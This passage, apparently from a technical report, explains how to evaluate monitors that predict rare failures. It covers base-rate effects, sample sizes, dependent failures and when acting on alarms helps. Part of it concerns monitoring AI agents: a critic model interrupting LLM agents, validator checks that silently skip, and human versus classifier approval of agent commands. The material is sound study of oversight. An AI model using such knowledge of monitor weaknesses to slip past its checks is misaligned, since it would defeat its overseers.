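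Some disks fail without warning. Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso studied more than 100,000 disks at Google for *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population* (2007). After its first scan error, a fault found during a routine check of the disk's surface, a disk was 39 times more likely to fail within 60 days than a disk with no scan errors. Yet more than 56 per cent of the disks that failed had shown none of the four strongest warning signs, so a predictor that used only those signs would detect fewer than 44 per cent of failures, whatever its threshold.

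Later predictors combine more measurements and perform much better in published tests. In *Hard Drive Failure Prediction Using Classification and Regression Trees*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2014) detected over 95 per cent of failures in records of 25,792 disks, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. In *Making Disk Failure Predictions SMARTer!*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2020) analysed 380,000 disks at 64 sites over two months, adding data on each disk's performance and location to its own error records. Their models had an average F-measure of 0.95 with a prediction horizon of ten days, which is ample time to copy a disk. The F-measure combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and a model that scored 95 per cent on both would reach 0.95.

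Both results come from recorded data, which can make a predictor seem more accurate than it is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Service Availability of Cloud Systems by Predicting Disk Error*, warn that if researchers divide the records into training and test sets at random, a model can learn from data recorded after the days it has to predict. Models that did well in such tests did worse in Microsoft's live service, where about 3 disks in 10,000 developed a fault each day.

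The best evidence that acting on predictions helps comes from experiments in live data centres. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) describe Narya, a Microsoft system that predicts failures of whole servers as well as disks. Narya can stop assigning new work to a suspect server, move customers' programs elsewhere or restart the server. It tries different responses on comparable servers and increasingly chooses those that cause the fewest interruptions. Over 15 months in operation, it reduced interruptions by 26 per cent compared with Microsoft's earlier fixed rules. This reduction is much smaller than a detection rate of 95 per cent might suggest, partly because the old rules already prevented some interruptions and a response can itself interrupt a customer.

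### Conditions that the successes share

These cases are well known rather than representative, so they can suggest what makes a protective system succeed but not prove it.

| System | Main evidence of danger | Response | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Position compared with a terrain map | A pull-up lasting seconds | An interrupted manoeuvre |
| Emergency braking | Gap and closing speed | Braking | Possibly a collision from behind |
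| Disk prediction | Error counts and performance | Copying data, replacing the disk | Some wasted work and hardware |
| MCAS, original version | One angle-of-attack vane | Repeated nose-down adjustment | Loss of the aircraft |
| Uber's software | Type and predicted path of each object | A pause, then an alert or braking | An abrupt stop |

The successful systems predict something closely tied to what they measure. An aircraft's path over the next few seconds depends largely on its speed and position, but a pedestrian's path also depends on what the pedestrian decides to do. The gap between 49 per cent for front-to-rear crashes and 8.5 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists also suggests this, although the two figures cover different kinds of crash.

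Their responses also do limited harm when the alarm is false. MCAS had no limit on how often it acted and no check on its sensor, so a single bad reading could endanger the aircraft. Both failed designs relied on a person to correct the machine within seconds. People sometimes manage this, as the earlier Lion Air crew did, but Auto GCAS works even if the pilot is unconscious.

The designers of Auto GCAS and Uber's software both delayed the response to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS calculates how long it can wait and still recover, which is the switching condition of the Simplex architecture. Uber's software waited one second regardless of how much time was left.

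## Measuring how well a monitor detects rare failures

Unlike data-centre disks, most safety-critical machines produce very few failures for engineers to learn from. This makes a monitor's alarms harder to trust and its detection rate harder to measure.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 ends in failure, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of failures but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the runs that succeed. In a million runs there are 100 failures, and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 runs, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are true.

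In general, if π is the failure prevalence, D the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)f).

Statisticians call this share the precision. When failures are rare, it depends much more on f than on D. Raising the detection rate in the example to 100 per cent leaves the precision at about 1 per cent. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the prevalence.

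People tend to notice the low false-alarm rate and overlook the prevalence, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described its consequences for intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer systems. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), most machine-learning detectors still have false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and very few achieve 1 in 1,000. Because of the base rate, a detector of malicious commands described in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) produced far more false alarms than its developers expected.

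### What summary scores hide

ROC-AUC is the probability that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, and it does not depend on how common failures are. If the monitor in the example has only two scores, "alarm" and "no alarm", its ROC-AUC is 0.99. The ROC-AUC would still be 0.99 if half of all runs failed, but then 99 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be true.

ROC-AUC can rank a worse monitor above a better one. Suppose a monitor gives 90 per cent of failures a higher score than any successful run, but can't distinguish the other 10 per cent from successful runs. Its ROC-AUC is only 0.95, yet with a suitable threshold it detects 90 per cent of failures with no false alarms. ROC-AUC gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but only the very lowest are usable when failures are rare.

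Accuracy, the share of runs a monitor classifies correctly, is even less useful. A monitor that never raises an alarm would score 99.99 per cent, while the one in the example would score only 99 per cent.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) uses average precision alongside ROC-AUC. Average precision summarises precision at different detection rates, so it depends on prevalence, but only in the test data. They found that anomalies make up 1 to 10 per cent of the data in most published experiments, while estimates for many security applications are about 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The monitor in the example would have a precision of 84 per cent on a test set with 5 per cent failures, but 0.1 per cent in service if 1 run in 100,000 failed.

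### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor misses a share m of failures, the probability that it detects n independent failures in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 1 per cent, this probability falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. An evaluator who has tested the monitor on 299 failures without a miss can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures. If 1 run in 10,000 fails, it takes about 3 million runs to collect 299 failures.

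| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failures needed, all detected | Runs needed at 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 590,000 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |

If the monitor misses one failure, supporting the 1 per cent claim takes 473 failures instead of 299. Service records alone would have to include at least 149 impending crashes to confirm the 98 per cent claimed for Auto GCAS, but the system is credited with saving only 13 pilots.

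The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate because harmless runs are plentiful. About 30,000 harmless runs without an alarm are enough to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A study can therefore measure its false-alarm rate precisely even when its estimate of the detection rate is very uncertain.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies the same reasoning to protection systems, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor. These systems have to act only when the plant becomes dangerous, which is called a "demand". Engineers need about 4,600 demands without a failure to claim with 99 per cent confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, and about 46,000 to claim the same for 1 in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear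 power station.

Such a test is valid only if each type of demand is as likely in the test as in operation, and if the evaluators can reliably judge whether the response was correct. Littlewood and colleagues also recommend treating a program as new and restarting the count after each fix, because a bad fix could make the program worse by any amount. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a learned monitor needs to test it on another 299 failures.

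### Simulated and injected failures

Few developers can observe 3 million runs, so they create failures in a simulator or inject faults into a working system, for example by adding noise to a camera image. They can collect 299 failures quickly this way, but the resulting detection rate applies only to failures like the ones they created.

The mix of failures in a test can distort a monitor's measured performance. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several threats to a vision network: errors on familiar scenes, objects outside its categories, noisy images, familiar objects in unusual situations (such as an overturned truck), and deliberate attacks. A monitor that detects one kind of error may miss another, so they recommend testing it against every threat the safety analysis identifies.

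For example, suppose a monitor detects 99 per cent of failures caused by noise and 40 per cent of those caused by unusual situations. Noise is easy to inject, so the developers test the monitor on 90 failures caused by noise and 10 caused by unusual situations, and it detects 93 per cent of them. If the two kinds are equally common on the road, the real detection rate is about 70 per cent. The developers can correct this by weighting each kind by its real frequency, but only for kinds they have thought of and whose frequency they know.

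Artificial failures may also be too easy to detect. A completely black image is much more obvious than a slightly misaligned camera. Emmott and colleagues warn that real data are more complex and irregular than synthetic data, and recommend taking both normal and anomalous examples from real processes. A test can also make anomalies too hard to detect if it contains many near-identical ones, because a detector that looks for isolated data points may treat them as normal.

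A simulator can't produce a failure if it doesn't model the cause, however many runs it performs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of safety in robots, notes that physical tests are limited too, because they cover few situations and last a short time. A monitor that detects every failure created in these tests may therefore still miss failures that happen in service, though one that misses obvious injected faults is inadequate.

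### When the monitor and the system fail together

A monitor will probably miss a larger share of the situations in which the controller fails than of dangerous situations overall, because fog that hides a pedestrian from the controller's camera may hide the pedestrian from the monitor's camera too. Suppose a controller fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1 dangerous situation in 1,000. Accidents will occur on 1 demand in a million only if the monitor also misses just 1 in 1,000 of the situations in which the controller fails, so the actual rate is probably higher.

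Researchers first analysed this problem for systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Littlewood and colleagues review a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each demand x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two teams develop their programs independently, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

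E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the probability under the assumption of independent failures. The second is zero only if all demands are equally difficult, which is very unlikely. In general, if one program fails, the demand is probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

In one numerical example, 99 per cent of demands cause no program to fail, and the other 1 per cent vary in difficulty. A single program fails on 0.58 per cent of demands on average. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003 per cent of demands, but the actual figure is 0.37 per cent, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

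An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports the model's main prediction. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is weak evidence about any particular system.

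Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between these functions replaces the variance in the original model. The covariance can be negative if one method works best where the other is weak. This is a reason to give a monitor a different sensor and principle of operation from the controller's. It does not justify assuming that the two fail independently, because engineers can rarely measure the covariance. Planted errors may be a poor guide to it. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and a negative one in an experiment with planted errors, though Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error case rather contrived.

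Because of this dependence, a detection rate may also no longer hold after the controller is updated. Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations in a million hours, and its monitor catches 90 of them. Engineers then improve the controller and eliminate 80 of these situations, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor still misses 10 of the remaining 20. At the old detection rate of 90 per cent, engineers would expect 2 accidents, but there are still 10 because the detection rate has fallen to 50 per cent.

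### Monitors that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that engineers can multiply probabilities if one channel is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it might have no faults that could cause a critical failure. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has a software protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one.

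Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so if p_A and p_B are known, whether A fails on a random demand is independent of whether B is perfect. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

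Assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the requirements were misunderstood, which also casts doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that a shared fault defeats both channels. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 2 in 100,000. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would only roughly halve the bound, because C would still be 10⁻⁵.

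*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, revisits the problem of linked estimates. Littlewood and Povyakalo take another approach: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

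Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for a main system with a monitor. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where M is the rate of failures due to shared parts such as sensors, F is the main system's failure rate, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The bound suits small monitors that engineers have formally verified or generated from a rule. It isn't useful for a neural detector that is known to miss some failures, because P is then 1.

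The bound also assumes that the monitor checks the right property. Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which this assumption failed:

- In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor measured the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of them could no longer send commands, yet the system still treated it as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning.
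- In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll. A monitor interpreted any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor's alarm caused the connection to reset, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

The A300's monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, so comparing it with its specification would not have revealed the problem.

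### Checks that never run

A monitor can also fail by not running when it is needed. In *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, Xu (2026) examined 13 automatic checks on a publicly used software agent that creates interactive programs from written requests, to find out which checks were reliable enough to block a release. Some checks read the program's source code, and others load the program in a browser and test it.

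Xu counted a program as broken if an AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it did not work. A program counted as acceptable if it had passed the judge, been published and drawn no complaints. The table shows five of the checks.

| Check | Alarms on broken programs | Alarms on acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Script errors | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 |
| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 |
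| Interaction test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 |
| Blank screen | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 |

After Xu corrected for the number of checks, only the first two distinguished broken programs from acceptable ones. Even the script-error check, the best of them, would raise more false alarms than true ones if 10 per cent of programs were broken.

The test software skipped the checks that needed a running program when it judged a program unsafe to test, and recorded each skipped check as a pass. Across four samples, it skipped them for 144 of 895 broken programs but only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. If the software skips a share s of broken programs, a check that depends on it can detect at most 1 − s of them, which here was 83 to 84 per cent. This limit did not apply to the script-error check, which observes the program while it loads.

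The skips were a good warning sign. Treating "unsafe to test" as an alarm would have caught 16 per cent of broken programs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. If 10 per cent of programs were broken, about 95 per cent of these alarms would be true, a much higher share than for the script-error check.

Xu also tested a blank-screen check that raised an alarm only if every point it sampled had nearly the same colour. It detected none of the 90 programs that people had labelled as blank. Adjusting the threshold would probably not have been enough, because a similar measure, the screen's average brightness, barely separated blank screens from acceptable ones (ROC-AUC 0.59).

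The study covers one service over a short period, its four samples may overlap, and its labels depend partly on the AI judge. The 84 per cent limit is therefore specific to this service. But the same problem can affect any monitor that relies on the system working, such as one that reads a log that the program stops writing when it crashes.

### What an evaluation should report

Percentages alone can't show how much evidence lies behind them. A developer whose monitor detected all of 50 failures can report a detection rate of 100 per cent, but the monitor could still miss up to 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A credible evaluation of a monitor for rare failures should give:

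- **Counts:** the number of failed and successful runs, the number of alarms on each, and confidence intervals for the detection and false-alarm rates.
- **Prevalence:** the share of runs that failed in the test, the share expected in service, and the precision at the second figure.
- **False alarms in service units:** a monitor that checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. The measured rate matters more than the target. In *RESCUE* (2026), a robot monitor had a false-alarm rate of 7.25 per cent, when anything above about 1 per cent made acting on its alarms cost more than it saved.
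- **Lead time:** the share of failures detected before the point of no return.
- **Origin and type of failures:** separate detection rates for natural, simulated and injected failures, and for each known threat.
- **Checks that did not run:** Xu recommends recording whether each check raised an alarm, ran without raising one, or did not run.
- **Dependence:** the version of the system that the monitor was watching, the parts they share, and the detection rate on that system's own failures.
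- **Labels and simple baselines:** who decided which runs had failed, and how well a trivial rule performs on the same data, since such a rule exposed the flawed labels in CatchBench.

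## Deciding whether an alarm is worth acting on

A monitor can predict failures correctly and still make a system worse. Responding to an alarm may save a run from failure, but it may also ruin one that would have succeeded. Engineers therefore have to measure how responses affect outcomes as well as how often the alarms are right.

### The rescue-and-spoil threshold

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare the same tasks with and without intervention. Let p be the failure prevalence without intervention, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Rescues add pr to the success rate and spoiled runs subtract (1 − p)d, so the success rate changes by

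pr − (1 − p)d.

This is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

Suppose intervention rescues 30 per cent of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.3) and spoils 10 per cent of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.1). Intervention then raises the success rate only if more than 25 per cent of runs would otherwise fail. If 10 per cent would fail, then in 1,000 runs intervention rescues 30 of the 100 failures and spoils 90 of the 900 successes, so the success rate falls from 90 to 84 per cent. If 40 per cent would fail, it rescues 120 runs and spoils 60, so the success rate rises from 60 to 66 per cent.

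Both r and d depend on the monitor and the response. If a monitor detects 60 per cent of failures and the response rescues half of those, r = 0.3. If the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent and the response ruins half of the runs it needlessly interrupts, d = 0.1. Engineers can therefore lower the threshold by reducing false alarms or by finding a response that ruins fewer of the runs it interrupts.

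### Three agents and a critic

Vasudev and colleagues tested the rule on three software agents. Their monitor, which they call a critic, was a small language model that estimated the probability that a run would fail. It had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data. When its estimate exceeded 60 per cent, the runtime either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the agent's text. The researchers tried each response with and without a correction for overconfident estimates, for a total of four variants.

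The tasks were 100 questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), 30 assignments for a general assistant (GAIA) and 202 simulated household chores (ALFWorld).

| Tasks | Agent | Success without intervention | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| Questions | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Questions | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
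| Assistant | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| Assistant | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| Assistant | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| Chores | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Chores | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Chores | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Intervention raised success only on the chores, where the agents nearly always failed. The largest gain there was 2.8 points, which the researchers treat as a sign that intervention helps rather than a precise estimate of how much.

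In every run that the critic's interventions spoiled, the agent would have answered correctly within its first step or two. One agent was asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and had the answer immediately. The critic interrupted it, and the agent began searching. The critic then interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of unanswered questions rose from 3 to 46 per cent. A ban on early interventions would prevent some of this harm, but late interventions alone did not improve Qwen's results on the chores.

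Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning intervention on. Their own pilot, with Qwen on 50 chores, gave p = 89 per cent, r = 12 per cent and d = 56 per cent. Since p was above the resulting threshold of 82 per cent, the pilot correctly predicted a benefit. But Qwen solved only about 5 of the 50 chores per run, so the estimate of d is rough.

The published values of r and d are also hard to reuse. For Qwen on the questions and assistant tasks combined, the paper lists 66 rescued runs and 31 spoiled runs, although success fell in every variant. This discrepancy doesn't affect the rule, which is simple arithmetic, but a developer would need to measure r and d again.

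### How much accuracy matters

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the critic's accuracy matters less than how the agent reacts to being interrupted, but their figures support only part of this. In one set of 100 questions, the critic intervened at least three times on 78, although Qwen alone failed only 42. The critic must therefore have repeatedly interrupted Qwen on at least 36 of the 58 questions it could answer unaided. At the chosen threshold, the critic's false-alarm rate was very high despite its good ROC-AUC.

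The researchers also calculated that a perfect critic, which interrupts only failing runs, would raise success on the questions by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The real critic lowered MiniMax's success by more than 25 points. A more accurate critic can therefore turn a large loss into a gain, but the response to an alarm limits how large that gain can be.

Running every task twice and always choosing the better result would do at least as well as the perfect critic, raising success by 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This works only if a mistaken run does no lasting harm, and nobody has a perfect way of choosing. Qwen solved about a quarter of its failed questions by trying again, so some of the pilot's apparent rescues and spoiled runs are luck. A second set of runs without intervention would show how many.

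### Replaying a robot's failures

A low rescue rate can mean that alarms come too late or that the response is useless. *RESCUE*, by researchers at the Australian research agency CSIRO, separates the two by replaying a simulated robot's run from many saved moments:

1. The robot attempts a task as usual, while the simulator saves the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps.
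2. The researchers restore a saved moment and let the robot continue, at least four times, with small random disturbances to its arm.
3. They restore the same moment and run a scripted recovery instead. The arm freezes, in some cases lowers and releases what it holds, and then retracts before the policy resumes.
4. They count the moment as recoverable if either response has an estimated chance of at least 50 per cent of completing the task in the time left.

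The study used two vision-language-action policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. It covered 1,562 ordinary runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 replays. To check the method, the researchers restored 3,000 moments without changing anything, and the robot repeated its recorded movements exactly every time.

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on tasks with altered conditions, such as noisy camera images. Only 14 of these runs had a saved moment from which the robot would likely have succeeded by just continuing. Including moments from which the scripted recovery would likely have worked raises the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, neither response was likely to work from any saved moment, so even a perfect alarm would probably not have rescued them.

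In runs where continuing could still have worked, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 44 of 220. With the scripted recovery, it came at step 64. But the script did not help π0.5, and it made things worse when the researchers deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT. In one such test, 50 of 51 failures had a recoverable moment if the robot continued, compared with 43 if it used the script. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the responses available, and engineers have to test each one.

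If the robot simply continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and such a moment. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems. For OpenVLA-OFT, the chance to recover ended so early that alarms at random times were also too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures.

### How many false alarms a robot can afford

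The simplest response is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. RESCUE calculates the highest false-alarm rate, f*, at which this is no more expensive than ignoring every alarm. In slightly rearranged form, the formula is

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × qG/L,

where G = c(T − t) and L = 1 + K − c(T′ − t′). All costs are in resets, so one reset costs 1.

- **p/(1 − p)** is the number of failed runs for every successful one.
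- **q** is the detection rate.
- **G** is the saving from a correct alarm. The robot has to reset and try again anyway, so it saves only the steps between the alarm at t and the end of the failed run at T. Each step costs c.
- **L** is the loss from a false alarm. The robot pays for a reset and for K, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start. It saves the steps between the alarm at t′ and the moment T′ when the interrupted run would have succeeded.

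The researchers set c so that a typical successful run counts as a tenth of a reset. They applied the formula to a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7 per cent of runs failed. The monitor detected 88 per cent of those failures, on average at step 133 of 220. A correct alarm saved 0.09 resets and a false one lost 1.24, so it took about 14 correct alarms to make up for one false alarm. Acting on the alarms would help only if the false-alarm rate were below 1.0 per cent. The monitor's actual rate was about 7 per cent, and acting on its alarms raised the average loss per completed task from 0.30 resets to 0.38.

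Better detection would raise the tolerable false-alarm rate only slightly. Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms occurred. Real monitors can far exceed such a limit. The researchers set one modelled on SAFE for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but its rate on new tasks was 26.5 per cent.

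In the two main sets of tests, acting on a monitor's alarms was never clearly better than doing nothing. Switching the response from a reset to the scripted recovery made the net loss from acting 3 to 13 times smaller, but still brought no clear benefit. Acting did help in some tests where the weakened policy failed more often. At a failure prevalence of 34 per cent, acting on the SAFE-style monitor's alarms saved 0.04 resets per completed task.

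These results come from simulation, where nothing breaks and a reset always works. The researchers assumed the losses rather than measuring them. When they varied the value of a successful run's time from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, acting on the progress monitor's alarms still lost more than ignoring them, but they tried no other kind of loss. All 262 failures were timeouts, in which the robot lost only time, so a correct alarm could save very little. The tolerable rates of 1 to 3 per cent therefore don't apply to a robot that can hurt someone.

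### When the failure is an injury

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 would injure a bystander, the monitor stops half of these runs in time, and the operator would accept 10,000 needless resets to prevent one injury. In 10,000 runs, the monitor prevents 5 of 10 injuries, and the operator would accept 50,000 resets for that. A false alarm counts as about 11 resets, one for the reset and the extra time, and 10 for the new attempt's own 1 in 1,000 risk of injury. The operator can therefore accept about 4,500 false alarms, or 45 per cent of the harmless runs.

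The figure of 10,000 is a value judgement, and the calculation gives credit only for alarms that come before the point of no return.

The response must also be safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that no response is safe in every situation, and that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. If 1 needless stop in 100 injures someone, each false alarm does, on average, additional harm equivalent to 100 resets, and the acceptable false-alarm rate falls from 45 to about 4.5 per cent.

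At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, this monitor would cause about 10 injuries in 10,000 runs and prevent 5. The rescue-and-spoil rule leads to the same conclusion without assigning a value to an injury. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the threshold is 0.2 per cent, twice the actual prevalence.

### Time to take over

People respond to alarms later and less consistently than automated systems do. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.7 seconds. An alarm timed for the average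 driver comes too late for the drivers who take far longer.

The car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to brake. If the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the alarm must come 79 metres from the obstacle, compared with 35 metres for the automatic system. Experiments often warn drivers 7 seconds before the car would reach the danger, which is 140 metres at this speed, yet some researchers found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. The recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds and leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver has taken over to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre.

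A car can ask its driver to take over too early. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and some may not respond. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a margin, but the right size for that margin is still uncertain.

### Habituation to false alarms

People may also respond more slowly after many needless alarms. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. The table shows estimates, from a statistical model fitted to the recordings, of how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm.

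| Needless alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Habituation would explain this pattern, but so might workload, which the sample was too small to adjust for. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and found a much weaker effect on urgent alarms. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and each additional second of delay took 128 extra alarms an hour. They typically took 132 seconds to confirm low-severity alarms, and only about 5 extra alarms an hour added a second. Staff may therefore slow down mainly for alarms they expect to be unimportant.

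People who approve a software agent's actions face a similar stream of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. This alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. In a test by Anthropic, summarised by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 14 per cent. Their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, with no decline. Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier, so independent measurements would be valuable. A full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked.

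The effect of habituation on the rescue-and-spoil rule depends on which alarms people ignore. If they ignore half of all alarms, true and false alike, r and d both halve, so the threshold stays the same but the alarms do half as much good or harm. If they ignore only false alarms, d falls and r doesn't, which lowers the threshold. In the example with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, ignoring half of the false alarms reduces the threshold from 25 to 14 per cent. Grading alarms by severity may help people ignore only the false ones, if the grades are accurate.
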